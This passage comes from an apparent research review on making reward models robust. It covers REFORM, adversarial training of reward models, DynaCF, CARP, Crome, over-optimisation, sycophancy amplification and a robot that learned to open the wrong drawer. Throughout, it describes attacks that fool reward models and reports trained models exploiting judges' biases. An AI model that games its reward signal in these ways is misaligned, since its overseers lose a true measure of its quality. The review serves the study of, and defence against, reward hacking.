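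The table covers only failing movements, however, so it fails the third condition for a fair test. If a new model gave lower values to everything, including successes, its value optimism would fall even if it were no better at recognizing failure. The wrist-tilt result is some evidence against this, because those two models didn't lower the values of wrist-tilt failures. But the models in the other rows had trained on wrist tilt, the alteration that raised false alarms most in the full experiment, from 35% to 68% of successful wrist-tilt movements. Without AUROC or false alarms for the models in the table, we can't tell how much of the improvement for grip and release is real.

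### New tasks instead of new failures

Xu and colleagues also tested the main model on three other sets of LIBERO tasks. The altered recordings in its training data came only from the Goal set, although all the models had trained on ordinary data from every set. This time they report both AUROC and false alarms.

| Set of tasks | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
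|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.522 | 0.629 | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| Object | 0.466 | 0.587 | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.483 | 0.493 | 99.1% | 99.4% |

The repair partly carried over to two of the three sets, and false alarms hardly changed. AUROC rose slightly less than half as much on Spatial as on Goal. This is good evidence of transfer to new tasks, but it doesn't show whether the repair transfers to new kinds of failure, because the method uses the same families of alteration throughout. For a reward model, the equivalent would be training on false claims about history and testing on false claims about chemistry.

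In a different simulator, RoboCasa, researchers added altered recordings of grasping tasks to the training data and tested whether the model could detect failures at opening and closing drawers and doors. AUROC rose from 0.634 to 0.674, and reached 0.839 when they also added altered recordings of drawers and doors. Adding only the grasping recordings achieved about a fifth of the gain from adding both, although the second model also had more data. On a physical robot arm, a repair trained on moving a cup made almost no difference to predictions about picking up a cube.

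### How lower scores can look like a repair

On LIBERO-10, value optimism was 2.5% before and after the repair. The released model scored this low because it gave low values to almost everything, including over 99% of the successful movements. Its AUROC was close to chance, so its low value optimism doesn't show that it could detect failures.

In another experiment, training produced the same illusion, making the worse model look better to anyone who measured only the scores of bad examples. Xu and colleagues labelled all 822 altered recordings as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the failures used in training, value optimism fell to 10.3%, better than the 16.9% with correct labels. But the average value of successful movements also fell sharply, to 0.147. On new recordings, the average gap between successes and failures was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for the model trained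 with correct labels.

Ranking accuracy partly protects reward models from this mistake, because it compares two answers and an equal drop in both scores cancels out. That protection is lost when a study reports only how far the scores of flawed answers fell. It is also incomplete when only one answer in every test pair has the supposed flaw. Bharadwaj and colleagues' test with lists had this design, and the repaired models also rejected lists that people wanted.

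Xu and colleagues also compared inserted failures with natural ones. They trained one model on 140 altered movements that failed and another on 140 failures that the robot's own control program had produced, with the same number from each task. On the 484 test failures, the gap between successes and failures was 0.124 for the first model and 0.014 for the second. But all the test failures were altered movements, which favored the first model because only it had trained on those kinds of failure. A fair comparison would also test both models on natural failures. The second model's small gap is, in effect, another case of weak transfer, this time from natural failures to altered ones.

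CureWM's results may not carry over to language reward models. Language models could generalize better to flaws left out of training, because pretraining on text may give them a broader representation of quality than a world model has of failure. They could also generalize worse, because different physical mistakes can lead to the same visible result, such as a dropped cup, while false claims and missing caveats have no visible result in common.

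### Errors in reasoning

Process reward models are much closer to ordinary reward models, but they score each step of a written chain of reasoning instead of the whole answer. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, trained them on inserted logical errors. They began with a correct chain of symbolic reasoning and changed one step, for instance by using a rule backwards. A theorem prover then worked out what would follow from the mistake, so the rest of the chain stayed coherent. For most kinds of error, the prover also confirmed that the altered step didn't follow from the earlier ones. Chi and Wang then translated both chains into ordinary English.

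They tested the result on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in solutions to math problems. The scores are F1 scores, which are high only if a model both locates the errors in wrong solutions and accepts the correct ones.

| Training examples | Average F1 on mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 |
| 5,000 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 19.2 |

The training examples contained no mathematical derivations, so the model did learn something useful outside logic, but it's unclear what. It started as Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model whose score of 4.1 suggests it could barely do the task. Some of the gain may come from learning what the task is and how to respond, and a control model trained on the same number of ordinary examples would have shown how much. Chi and Wang also didn't hold out any type of error from training, and some errors, such as using a rule backwards, occur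 in both logic and algebra. They describe the transfer as preliminary.

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) compares models trained with and without extra examples from planning problems. On MR-Ben, a test of reasoning in subjects that include biology, physics and medicine, the models trained on planning were better at finding the first wrong step. They were especially good at catching errors in how a solution set up the problem, such as invalid assumptions. Solving planning problems requires checking that the conditions for each action hold, so this may be another case of transfer between closely related flaws.

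## Can training find the missing flaws without a list?

Crome needs a list of qualities, and Bharadwaj and colleagues needed a list of biases. Other methods search for answers that the reward model scores wrongly, or for training pairs that encourage wrong scores, and correct the training accordingly, so nobody has to name the flaws first. But you can't tell from a score alone that it is wrong, so every method needs a second source of judgement and can find only the flaws that source recognises.

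### Steering a language model towards wrong scores

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* introduces a method called REFORM, which looks for good answers with low scores and bad answers with high scores. The researchers tested it on two datasets about safety, Anthropic HH and PKU BeaverTails. To find a good answer with a low score, REFORM builds one token at a time:

1. A language model trained to write the preferred kind of answer proposes the five likeliest next tokens.
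2. The reward model scores the unfinished answer with each of the five added.
3. The program picks a token that gives a low score but is still fairly likely, then repeats the process.

If $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far, $\pi$ the language model's probability and $\alpha$ a constant, the next token is the $v$ that minimises

$$r(x, y_{<i}v) - \alpha \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The printed formula has a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens, but the published code favours likely ones. To find bad answers with high scores, the researchers instead use a language model trained on reversed labels and pick high-scoring tokens.

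One prompt was a question about how to launch a cyberattack on a bank. The search produced a refusal that began "No you shouldn't try to launch a CybeaR AttaCK", which scored −1.21, while an answer with suggestions for the attack scored 2.08.

The researchers run this search on 5% of the training pairs and keep the new answers that reverse the reward model's ranking. They add each one to the training data, paired with the original answer it should have beaten or lost to. They then train a new reward model from scratch. Training the existing model further on only the new pairs cut accuracy on ordinary PKU pairs from 68.8% to 51.5%, while training from scratch left it at 67.0%.

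The paper describes the additional data as 5%, but its table shows Anthropic HH growing from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, an increase of 10%. Both figures make sense if each selected pair can produce two new ones, one with a new good answer and one with a new bad answer. The table shows almost exactly two new pairs for every selected pair, so if it counted only successful searches, almost none could have failed. But the search for high-scoring bad answers sometimes did fail, so the table probably counts pairs before the failures were discarded.

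The table lists 340,296 pairs for RRM, the method that borrows answers from other prompts. That is exactly eight times the original data, the amount RRM's recipe produces before filtering. In RRM's own experiment, filtering reduced the total to about 3.4 times the original data, which would be roughly 146,000 pairs here. At that size, REFORM would still need only about a third as much data as RRM, rather than the seventh that the table's figures imply.

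### What REFORM's four tests measure

To test the new reward models, the researchers had Llama 3 70B alter answers by padding them or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. On average, the share of correctly ranked pairs fell less with REFORM than with ordinary training or RRM, although capitalisation was a partial exception. Accuracy on unaltered pairs dropped by three of the 512 test pairs for Anthropic HH and nine of 512 for PKU.

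However, the paper's examples of what the search found also include padding, odd capitals and misspellings. The new training pairs probably contained similar alterations, so by the earlier standard these results aren't a fair test of flaws left out of training. The tests also mostly measure whether the reward model ignores changes in presentation.

REFORM can make a reward model less sensitive to bad writing. For a question about what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank, its search produced a rambling refusal containing "bad rabbbiath". REFORM treats this refusal as better than a fluent answer suggesting dirt or cat litter. Training on such pairs teaches the reward model to overlook garbled text. The researchers accept this, arguing that readable prose should come mainly from the language model that writes the answers.

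The second source of judgement in REFORM is the two language models that write the good and bad answers, both of which learned from the same preference data as the reward model. Reversing the labels in that data produces a model that complies with harmful requests, because the labels are about such compliance. If no pair in the data isolates a missing caveat, reversing the labels won't produce a model that writes excellent answers with the caveat left out. REFORM can therefore find unfamiliar versions of differences already in the data, but it has no specific way to find a new kind of difference.

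### Training an attacker

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to attack a reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to recognise bad answers. The attacker learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that the first model scores highly and the second scores very low. If $R_1$ is the score from the model under attack and $R_2$ the score from the second model, the attacker's reward is

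$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the average score that the first model gives an ordinary chatbot's answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that an answer the first model scores below $T$ always gets a lower reward than one it scores above $T$. Both reward models' scores are on a common scale, and $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12, so the attacker gains most by finding answers that the second model scores very low. With $\lambda = 10$, an answer that scores 1 on the first model and −2 on the second gets a reward of 21, while one that scores 3 and 1 gets −7.

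Bukharin and colleagues keep an answer only if it scores above the threshold and the disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the normal level for an ordinary chatbot. They label each kept answer as worse than an ordinary answer with an above-average score, add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, and train a new reward model. Then they repeat the process by attacking the new model.

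No person labels these pairs. To check whether disagreement is a good substitute for human labels, the researchers used a large reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. Disagreement between two smaller reward models had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 for the attacker's answers. Disagreement therefore seems to be a useful sign of a bad answer only when it is extreme.

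They also attacked three leading reward models of the time. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacker's answer and a judge preferred the ordinary one.

| Reward model attacked | What the attacker found | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Answers that repeat the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
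| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Answers without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

A language model can be unreliable for checking the results of a search. People judged that most of the attacks on the Llama-based reward model had worked, but Llama 405B's figure was only 24%. It may share some of that reward model's weaknesses, since both belong to the Llama family. The language-model judges also had to prefer the same answer in both orders, which lowers their figures, but DeepSeek-R1 followed the same rule and its figure was 71%.

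Retraining on the attacks raised the RewardBench score of a smaller reward model only slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%, with the largest gain on hard chat (61.2% to 64.0%). Retraining helps most when developers optimise a chatbot against the reward model, which the next section covers. Two rounds of attack and retraining roughly triple the compute needed for RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the resulting chatbot worse, perhaps because the attacks are too similar.

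### Why disagreement misses shared errors

The method favours obvious flaws, such as gibberish and missing punctuation, over subtle ones, such as a plausible wrong date or a missing warning. This is because the attacker earns a large reward only when the second model scores an answer far below normal.

If both reward models ignore missing caveats, deleting a caveat changes neither $R_1$ nor $R_2$, so the attacker gets no reward for the deletion and doesn't learn to make it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss answers that all the reward models overrate. The risk is especially high in their controlled experiments, where the two reward models were trained on the same data in a different order. If that data doesn't isolate a flaw, neither model learns about it from the labels.

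Attacks on one leading reward model mostly failed against the others, so many weaknesses are specific to one model, and a second model can help find them. For a flaw that most preference datasets omit, a second model would be more useful if it were trained on different data, or specifically on accuracy or safety. But choosing such a model requires some idea of what the first one is missing.

### Asking what raised the score

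*RewardExplainer* describes a way to state the errors in words. A language model reads two answers and suggests which behaviours made the reward model prefer one of them. The method then tests each suggestion by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the first score rises and the second falls, the suggestion becomes a good example for training the explaining model. Suggestions that fail become bad examples. For one reward model, the trained model's explanations passed both tests 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o's.

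From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, the researchers obtained six suspected biases. They include padding, restating what the user said and sounding more decisive than the content justifies. As in Bharadwaj and colleagues' method, they added the biases to losing answers and trained the reward models further. On RewardHackBench, a test of such weaknesses, the results for three reward models were:

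| Reward model | Before | Equal amount of ordinary data | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary preference data alone produced 60–70% of each gain. On JudgeBiasBench, a second test of biases, the targeted pairs helped the first two models more. FsfairX, for instance, rose from 62.6% to 65.1% with ordinary data and to 70.4% with targeted pairs.

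This method is better suited to finding biases than insensitivity. It explains differences between scores, but a reward model that ignores missing caveats gives a response the same score with or without a caveat, so there is no difference to explain. Even if the method suggested that a caveat mattered, adding one wouldn't raise the score, so the suggestion would fail the test.

A search can also make things worse. One of the six biases is adding "precise uncertainty ranges or caveats" that make an answer seem more credible. In the paper's example, the edited answer adds a confidence level that nothing in the question supports, so a penalty is reasonable. But in medicine or law, answers often need caveats to be safe, and a reward model trained to penalize caveats could become less sensitive to their absence.

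### Measuring reliance on style during training

DynaCF, the reweighting method from Liu and colleagues, searches for training pairs that encourage shortcuts. Reweighting can't create sensitivity that the data doesn't support, as an earlier section explained, but the measurement DynaCF uses in its search needs neither a second reward model nor an oracle.

For each pair, let $m$ be the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and let $m'_k$ be the gap after the $k$-th superficial edit to the chosen answer. With $K$ edits, the sensitivity score and the pair's weight are

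$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k |m-m'_k| + \mu \cdot (\text{share of edits with } m'_k<0) \qquad\qquad w = \max(0.1,\ 1-s)$$

If removing the formatting shrinks a gap of 0.8 to 0.3, then $s$ is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much in that training step. If the gap falls to −0.2, the pair gets the minimum weight of 0.1. These sensitivity scores depend on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward would double the first term and reduce the weights without changing the ranking of the answers.

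Accuracy depended heavily on how often sensitivity was measured. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the four-billion-parameter model scored 40.2%, slightly below ordinary training, when sensitivity was measured only once, after a short warm-up. Measuring it more often steadily raised accuracy to the 50.0% mentioned earlier. An eight-billion-parameter model improved less, from 49.8% to 54.4%, and its overall RewardBench 2 score barely changed (67.9% to 68.0%).

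Liu and colleagues edit only chosen answers, so they can miss a shortcut in the rejected ones. Suppose many rejected answers open with a stock apology, and the reward model learns to penalise the apology instead of scoring what follows. The chosen answers have no apology to remove, so their scores stay stable under editing and these pairs keep their full weight. The researchers suggest editing both answers, which would fix this only if the editing rules covered stock apologies.

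Even with edits to both answers, the method would only look for edits that change the score too much. To find insensitivity, a developer would also have to make edits that *should* change the score, which again means deciding what makes an answer worse.

### Recovering the question from the answer

If an answer addresses a question properly, a reader should be able to work out the question from the answer. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a training signal with a method called CARP.

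They collected 20,000 prompts with four answers each, most of them by different language models. They converted each answer into a list of features with a sparse autoencoder and trained a simple linear model to predict the prompt's internal representation from those features. If $u$ contains the answer's features and $x$ is the prompt's representation, the prediction error is

$$s(u,x) = \lVert \hat L u + \hat b - x \rVert^2$$

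where $\hat L$ and $\hat b$ are the learned parameters. Lower is better. Different answers to the same prompt share its subject but vary in length and tone, so the linear model should learn to use the subject and ignore the style.

When GPT-4o-mini made answers longer or more flattering, the original answer had the lower error 87.7% of the time. Using four answers per prompt helped, since the same total number of answers spread across 80,000 different prompts gave 83.3%.

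The reward model then trains on a modified loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big((r_c - r_r) + k(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

The subscripts $c$ and $r$ stand for the chosen and rejected answers, and $k$ controls the strength of the signal. Suppose the reward model scores both answers equally. Ordinary training would multiply the update by 0.5. The multiplier rises to 0.73 if the chosen answer reflects the prompt better and the second term is −1, and falls to 0.27 if the chosen answer reflects it worse and the term is +1. Pairs therefore have more influence on training when the chosen answer is the more relevant one.

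For the larger model, Lu and colleagues set $k$ to 64,000 and turn off the extra term when $s_c - s_r$ exceeds 0.005. If both values use the same scale, the term can reach 320 points before it turns off, which would leave some pairs with almost no influence on training. The scales may differ, so anyone reproducing the method should check them.

The scores below are from RewardBench, for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. The RRM score is for Lu and colleagues' own version, which they adapted to a model that scores answers separately.

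| Section | Ordinary training | RRM | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.4% | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| Hard chat | 63.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 89.7% | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Reasoning | 82.9% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| All pairs | 83.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% |

CARP's lead over RRM comes mostly from safety, where RRM lost almost nine points. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, RRM scored higher across all pairs, at 75.5% compared with CARP's 74.5%. Refusals are a problem for both methods. A good refusal may reflect a harmful request less closely than an answer that complies, which is why Lu and colleagues turn off the extra term for the most extreme pairs.

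The signal detects relevance well but can't detect errors. When Lu and colleagues used it to tell chosen from rejected answers, it was right 48.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. They take this as a sign that it adds something human labels don't provide. But it was right only 47% of the time in mathematics, where the rejected answers are wrong solutions. A wrong solution can reflect the question just as well as a correct one, and so can the explanation of Schrödinger's cat that names entanglement instead of superposition. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that CARP may reward false answers that stay on topic, and they rely on the preference labels to prevent this.

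*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* also needs no list of spurious attributes. It divides the reward model's internal representation into two parts. Only one part determines the score, and training discourages the other from containing anything that predicts the reward. What belongs in each part still depends on the preference labels, so information about a missing caveat could end up in the discarded part if it was never needed to predict those labels.

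### Fewer errors, or different ones?

Repeated rounds of training can reduce the errors that a particular search looks for. After two rounds of Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues' attack no longer succeeded, and further rounds brought little benefit. But the same method supplied the training examples and tested the result, so the attack's failure shows only that the reward model resists this attack. Every round would have missed errors that the second reward model shares.

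A search can also miss an error that is there. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers planted biases in language-model judges and trained other models to earn high scores from them. They tested four biases, concerning particular words, format, tone and self-praise, on two datasets each. In two of the eight cases, the trained model didn't exploit the bias. The researchers suspect that the rewarded behaviour was too rare in those datasets for the model to discover it, and that longer training might have changed the result. An unsuccessful attack is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has no exploitable flaw.

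*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports the most direct test of what remains after retraining. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a chatbot for clinical counselling with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. During training, a language model read samples of the chatbot's answers and named 20 undesirable behaviours that the reward model seemed to encourage. The researchers then made about 15,000 new pairs in which the better answer showed none of these behaviours and the worse one showed at least one. They added these pairs to about 30,000 original examples and trained a new reward model.

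The reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose only slightly, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When Baldo and colleagues trained a chatbot against it, the same language model listed 15 undesirable behaviours. They describe these as mostly different from the first 20, but the two lists overlap more than that suggests. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears in both under the same title. Both lists also include, under slightly different names, repeating what the user just said, explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion, and turning a question into multiple choice.

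More than half of the original 20 descriptions are about excess length, but one of the new behaviours is closing a conversation with a single word, such as "Night." The new pairs may have pushed the reward model too far towards short answers, as a second training step on a reversed pair did in the three-weight model.

The lists can't show whether the new reward model has fewer errors in total. They depend on which behaviours the language model named, and they would probably differ somewhat even without retraining. When Baldo and colleagues kept the original reward model but trained the chatbot on longer conversations, the new list of 13 behaviours only partly matched the first. They also don't report how strongly each reward model favoured the original 20 behaviours. Scoring the same edited answers with both models would show whether retraining had weakened those preferences, even if new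 ones had taken their place.

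## Does the repair hold when answers are optimised against the reward model?

Ranking tests such as RewardBench use fixed pairs of answers, whereas best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning favour whichever answers score highest. A rare kind of answer that scores far too well hardly affects a ranking test, but optimisation can make it common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a change of distribution, which can make a reward model unreliable on the answers that optimisation produces even if the model fits its preference pairs well.

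The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the best-known evidence, which is from 2023. Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised answers against an imperfect reward model and graded the results with a stronger one. Beyond some point, more optimisation lowered the stronger model's grades, an effect called over-optimisation, which occurred with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N.

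### Dividing one unit of effort

Suppose one unit of effort goes into each answer, split among accuracy, completeness, clarity and necessary caveats. If $e_i$ is the effort spent on quality $i$, let the answer's true value be

$$V = \sqrt{e_1}+\sqrt{e_2}+\sqrt{e_3}+\sqrt{e_4}, \qquad e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4=1$$

Because of the square roots, the first bit of effort on a quality adds the most, so an even split is best. Its value is $4\times\sqrt{1/4}=2$.

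Now suppose the reward model's score includes only $k$ of the four square roots. Moving effort from an unscored quality to a scored one always raises the score, so optimisation puts no effort into the unscored qualities. Each scored quality gets $1/k$ of the effort, and the true value is $k\times\sqrt{1/k}=\sqrt{k}$.

| Qualities scored | Effort on each scored quality | Effort on each unscored quality | Score of an even four-way split | Score after optimisation | True value after optimisation |
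|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 1/4 | – | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Each patch to the reward model helps. But if caveats are the last quality to be added, they get no effort in either of the first two rows, so patching the third quality does nothing for them. And if the answers started with effort split evenly across all four qualities, optimising against a reward model that scores only three makes them worse. Their true value falls from 2 to 1.73 while their score rises from 1.50 to 1.73.

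The result is this stark partly because the qualities share a fixed budget, so more of one means less of another. If an answer could include a caveat without giving up anything else, removing the caveat wouldn't raise the score. Real answers fall between these two cases, because a caveat takes up a sentence that could have held another detail.

The example also assumes that the reward model ignores the fourth quality completely. If the score gives each square root a weight $w_i$, optimisation makes the effort on each quality proportional to $w_i^2$. With three weights of 1 and a fourth of 0.1, the fourth quality gets 0.3% of the effort, and the true value is 1.79. Raising the fourth weight to 0.5 increases that share to 7.7% and the true value to 1.94. Partial transfer to a flaw left out of training could therefore prevent most of the loss.

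Optimisation can also stop early. Stopping halfway between the even split and the three-quality optimum gives a true value of 1.97 and about half of the possible gain in score. Developers usually limit optimisation by penalising the language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends such limits but notes that they don't fix an unreliable reward.

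Answers rarely start with an ideal split of effort. Suppose half the effort is wasted at first and the other half is divided evenly, which gives a true value of 1.41. As effort moves steadily towards the three-quality optimum, the true value rises to 1.79 and then falls to 1.73, while the score keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, and it explains why a flawed reward model can still be useful for a while.

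### A longer list of criteria, and what it left out

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in real training. The researchers trained a language model on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. Another language model checked each answer against the list, and the result was the reward.

With a weak checker, the trained model exploited the checker's mistakes. The researchers had three stronger models recheck the criteria that the checker had just begun to mark as satisfied. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak checker, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

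The lists also left things out, and better checking didn't solve that problem. Judges using the criteria preferred answers from the model trained with the strong checker, while judges without the criteria preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. Most of the gains were on criteria about whether an answer contains something, which longer answers satisfy more easily. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, but it's what you'd expect from the four-quality example.

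*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect a judge's mistakes as they develop during training. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers, and a widening gap between the two judges' scores signals a possible problem. Both judges use the same criteria, so the gap wouldn't widen if answers got worse in a way the criteria don't cover.

### When does an ignored flaw become more common?

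Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general rule. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer has a certain flaw and 0 if it doesn't, and let $U$ be the share of the original model's answers that score no higher than this one. Best-of-N then changes the frequency of the flaw by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\ U^{N-1}\big)$$

The power $N-1$ puts more weight on the highest-scoring answers as N grows. If flawed answers are overrepresented among them, selection makes the flaw more common. Similarly, in reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift, when optimisation is weak, a flaw becomes more common if the answers that have it score above average.

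So insensitivity alone doesn't make a flaw more common. If missing caveats don't affect the reward model's score, and answers without caveats are otherwise no different, the covariance is zero and the flaw stays as common as before. It becomes more common when leaving out the caveat makes room for something that raises the score. For example, suppose half of all answers lack a necessary caveat, and their extra detail helps them win 60% of comparisons with answers that have one. Best-of-2 then picks an answer without the caveat 55% of the time.

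Shapira and colleagues tested the rule on questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question they generated 64 sycophantic answers, which agreed with the user, and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The sycophantic answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N chose sycophantic answers more often on those questions and less often on the others.

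### Crome when N grows

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome with best-of-N selection on WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests. Gemma-2-9B generated several answers to each request, and each reward model picked one. The table shows how often the answer picked for a harmful request was harmful.

| N | Untreated | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.76% | 32.47% | 32.18% |
| 4 | 36.13% | 35.88% | 34.63% |
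| 8 | 38.49% | 38.24% | 36.42% |
| 16 | 39.33% | 39.33% | 36.71% |
| 32 | 42.11% | 41.70% | 39.39% |

These figures rise with N for all three. If a reward model reliably penalised harmful answers, they would fall, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a safe answer. From N = 2 to N = 32, the increase is 9.4 points for the untreated model and 7.2 for Crome, so the repair slows the rise but doesn't stop it. Crome at N = 32 is about as unsafe as the untreated model at N = 16.

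This is surprising for a reward model that ranks 87% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly. Shapira and colleagues' rule implies that harmful answers must be more common at the very top of Crome's scores than further down. A general preference for answers that comply may be part of the reason, since refusals of harmless requests also fell with Crome, from 7.58% to 6.01%. They fell by a similar amount with the untreated model, from 7.39% to 5.80%, so Crome's advantage on harmful requests doesn't come from refusing many more harmless ones.

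Srivastava and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the answers that different reward models picked for RewardBench prompts. At N = 4, Crome's choice beat the untreated model's in 28% of cases and lost in 14%, with the rest tied. At N = 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. At every N, Crome won about two-thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties, so its advantage didn't grow with N. Wins and losses both rose because there were fewer ties. Ties were probably more common at N = 4 because two reward models choosing from only four answers often pick the same one.

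On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, Crome picked correct solutions more often than the other two models did. This check is useful because it doesn't rely on a language model to judge the answers.

### Training a chatbot on the reward model's choices

For DPO, the chatbot writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the chatbot trains on the resulting pairs. Liu and colleagues, who developed RRM, did this with Gemma-2-9B and tested the chatbots on AlpacaEval 2.0, as did Srivastava and colleagues. Both groups also included ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality in the score.

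| Experiment | Reward model | Win rate adjusted for length | Unadjusted win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Untreated | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| | ODIN | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
| | RRM | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| | Crome | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |
| Liu and colleagues | Untreated | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| | ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

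Crome has the highest adjusted win rate in its own experiment, 7.5 points above the untreated model. But its answers are only 4% shorter, and its unadjusted win rate is less than a point higher. One might expect a larger drop in length, since Crome handles short correct answers so much better in ranking tests.

RRM shortened answers by 29% in Liu and colleagues' experiment but lengthened them slightly in the other. ODIN raised the adjusted win rate by 15 points in one experiment and lowered it by 11 in the other. The two teams trained their reward models on different preference data, which may explain the differences. Whatever the reason, a repair's effect on a chatbot in one experiment is a poor guide to its effect in another.

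RRM also outperformed the untreated model with best-of-N. When Liu and colleagues raised N from 8 to 64, the adjusted win rate rose from 36.9% to 40.5% with the untreated model and from 47.7% to 62.8% with RRM. The answers RRM chose averaged 1,770 characters at both values of N, while the untreated model's averaged about 3,000. The tie pairs contributed little to the DPO results. Without them, the adjusted win rate was 51.7%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversations, rose slightly from 8.31 to 8.44.

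These figures show no sign of over-optimisation, but the tests were fairly mild. Best-of-64 can only pick from answers the original model wrote, and in both experiments the reward model ranked answers written before DPO changed the chatbot. A win rate could also miss a flaw that both the reward model and the judge overlook.

### Longer reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can go further because the language model changes as it trains and starts to write answers it would almost never have written before. Neither team reports a test with reinforcement learning, but Bukharin and colleagues compared RRM with their adversarial retraining method, Adv-RM. They found RRM quite strong, though training with Adv-RM was much more stable. With Adv-RM, the language model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In their controlled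 experiments, Adv-RM mainly delayed the decline in quality and raised peak quality only slightly.

They also cite earlier work in which averaging several reward models slowed the exploitation of errors but didn't prevent it. The damage from over-optimisation isn't always dramatic. Bukharin and colleagues trained chatbots against three leading reward models for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. In 18–24% of the comparisons, the reward model preferred the over-optimised answer while people preferred an ordinary one. In the controlled experiments, many over-optimised answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

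*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training. Chatbots trained against the resulting reward models drifted less from their original behaviour, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training brought no significant further improvement. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* reports better results after reinforcement learning in mathematics and dialogue without adding edited answers.

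These studies mostly measure overall quality, which can improve while one particular flaw spreads.

### A robot that learned to open the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images. The researchers also trained the same starting policy on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. In a wrong-drawer failure, the arm opened the upper drawer but not the middle one.

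| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong-drawer failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% |

A developer who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that training with Robometer worked. The same thing happened on a physical arm, where successes rose from 10.8% to 17.5% but wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2%.

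Robometer's overall accuracy didn't reveal the problem in advance either. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, close to guessing, when the failure involved the wrong drawer. Wrong-drawer failures made up only about a sixth of all failures before training, so they barely affected the overall figure.

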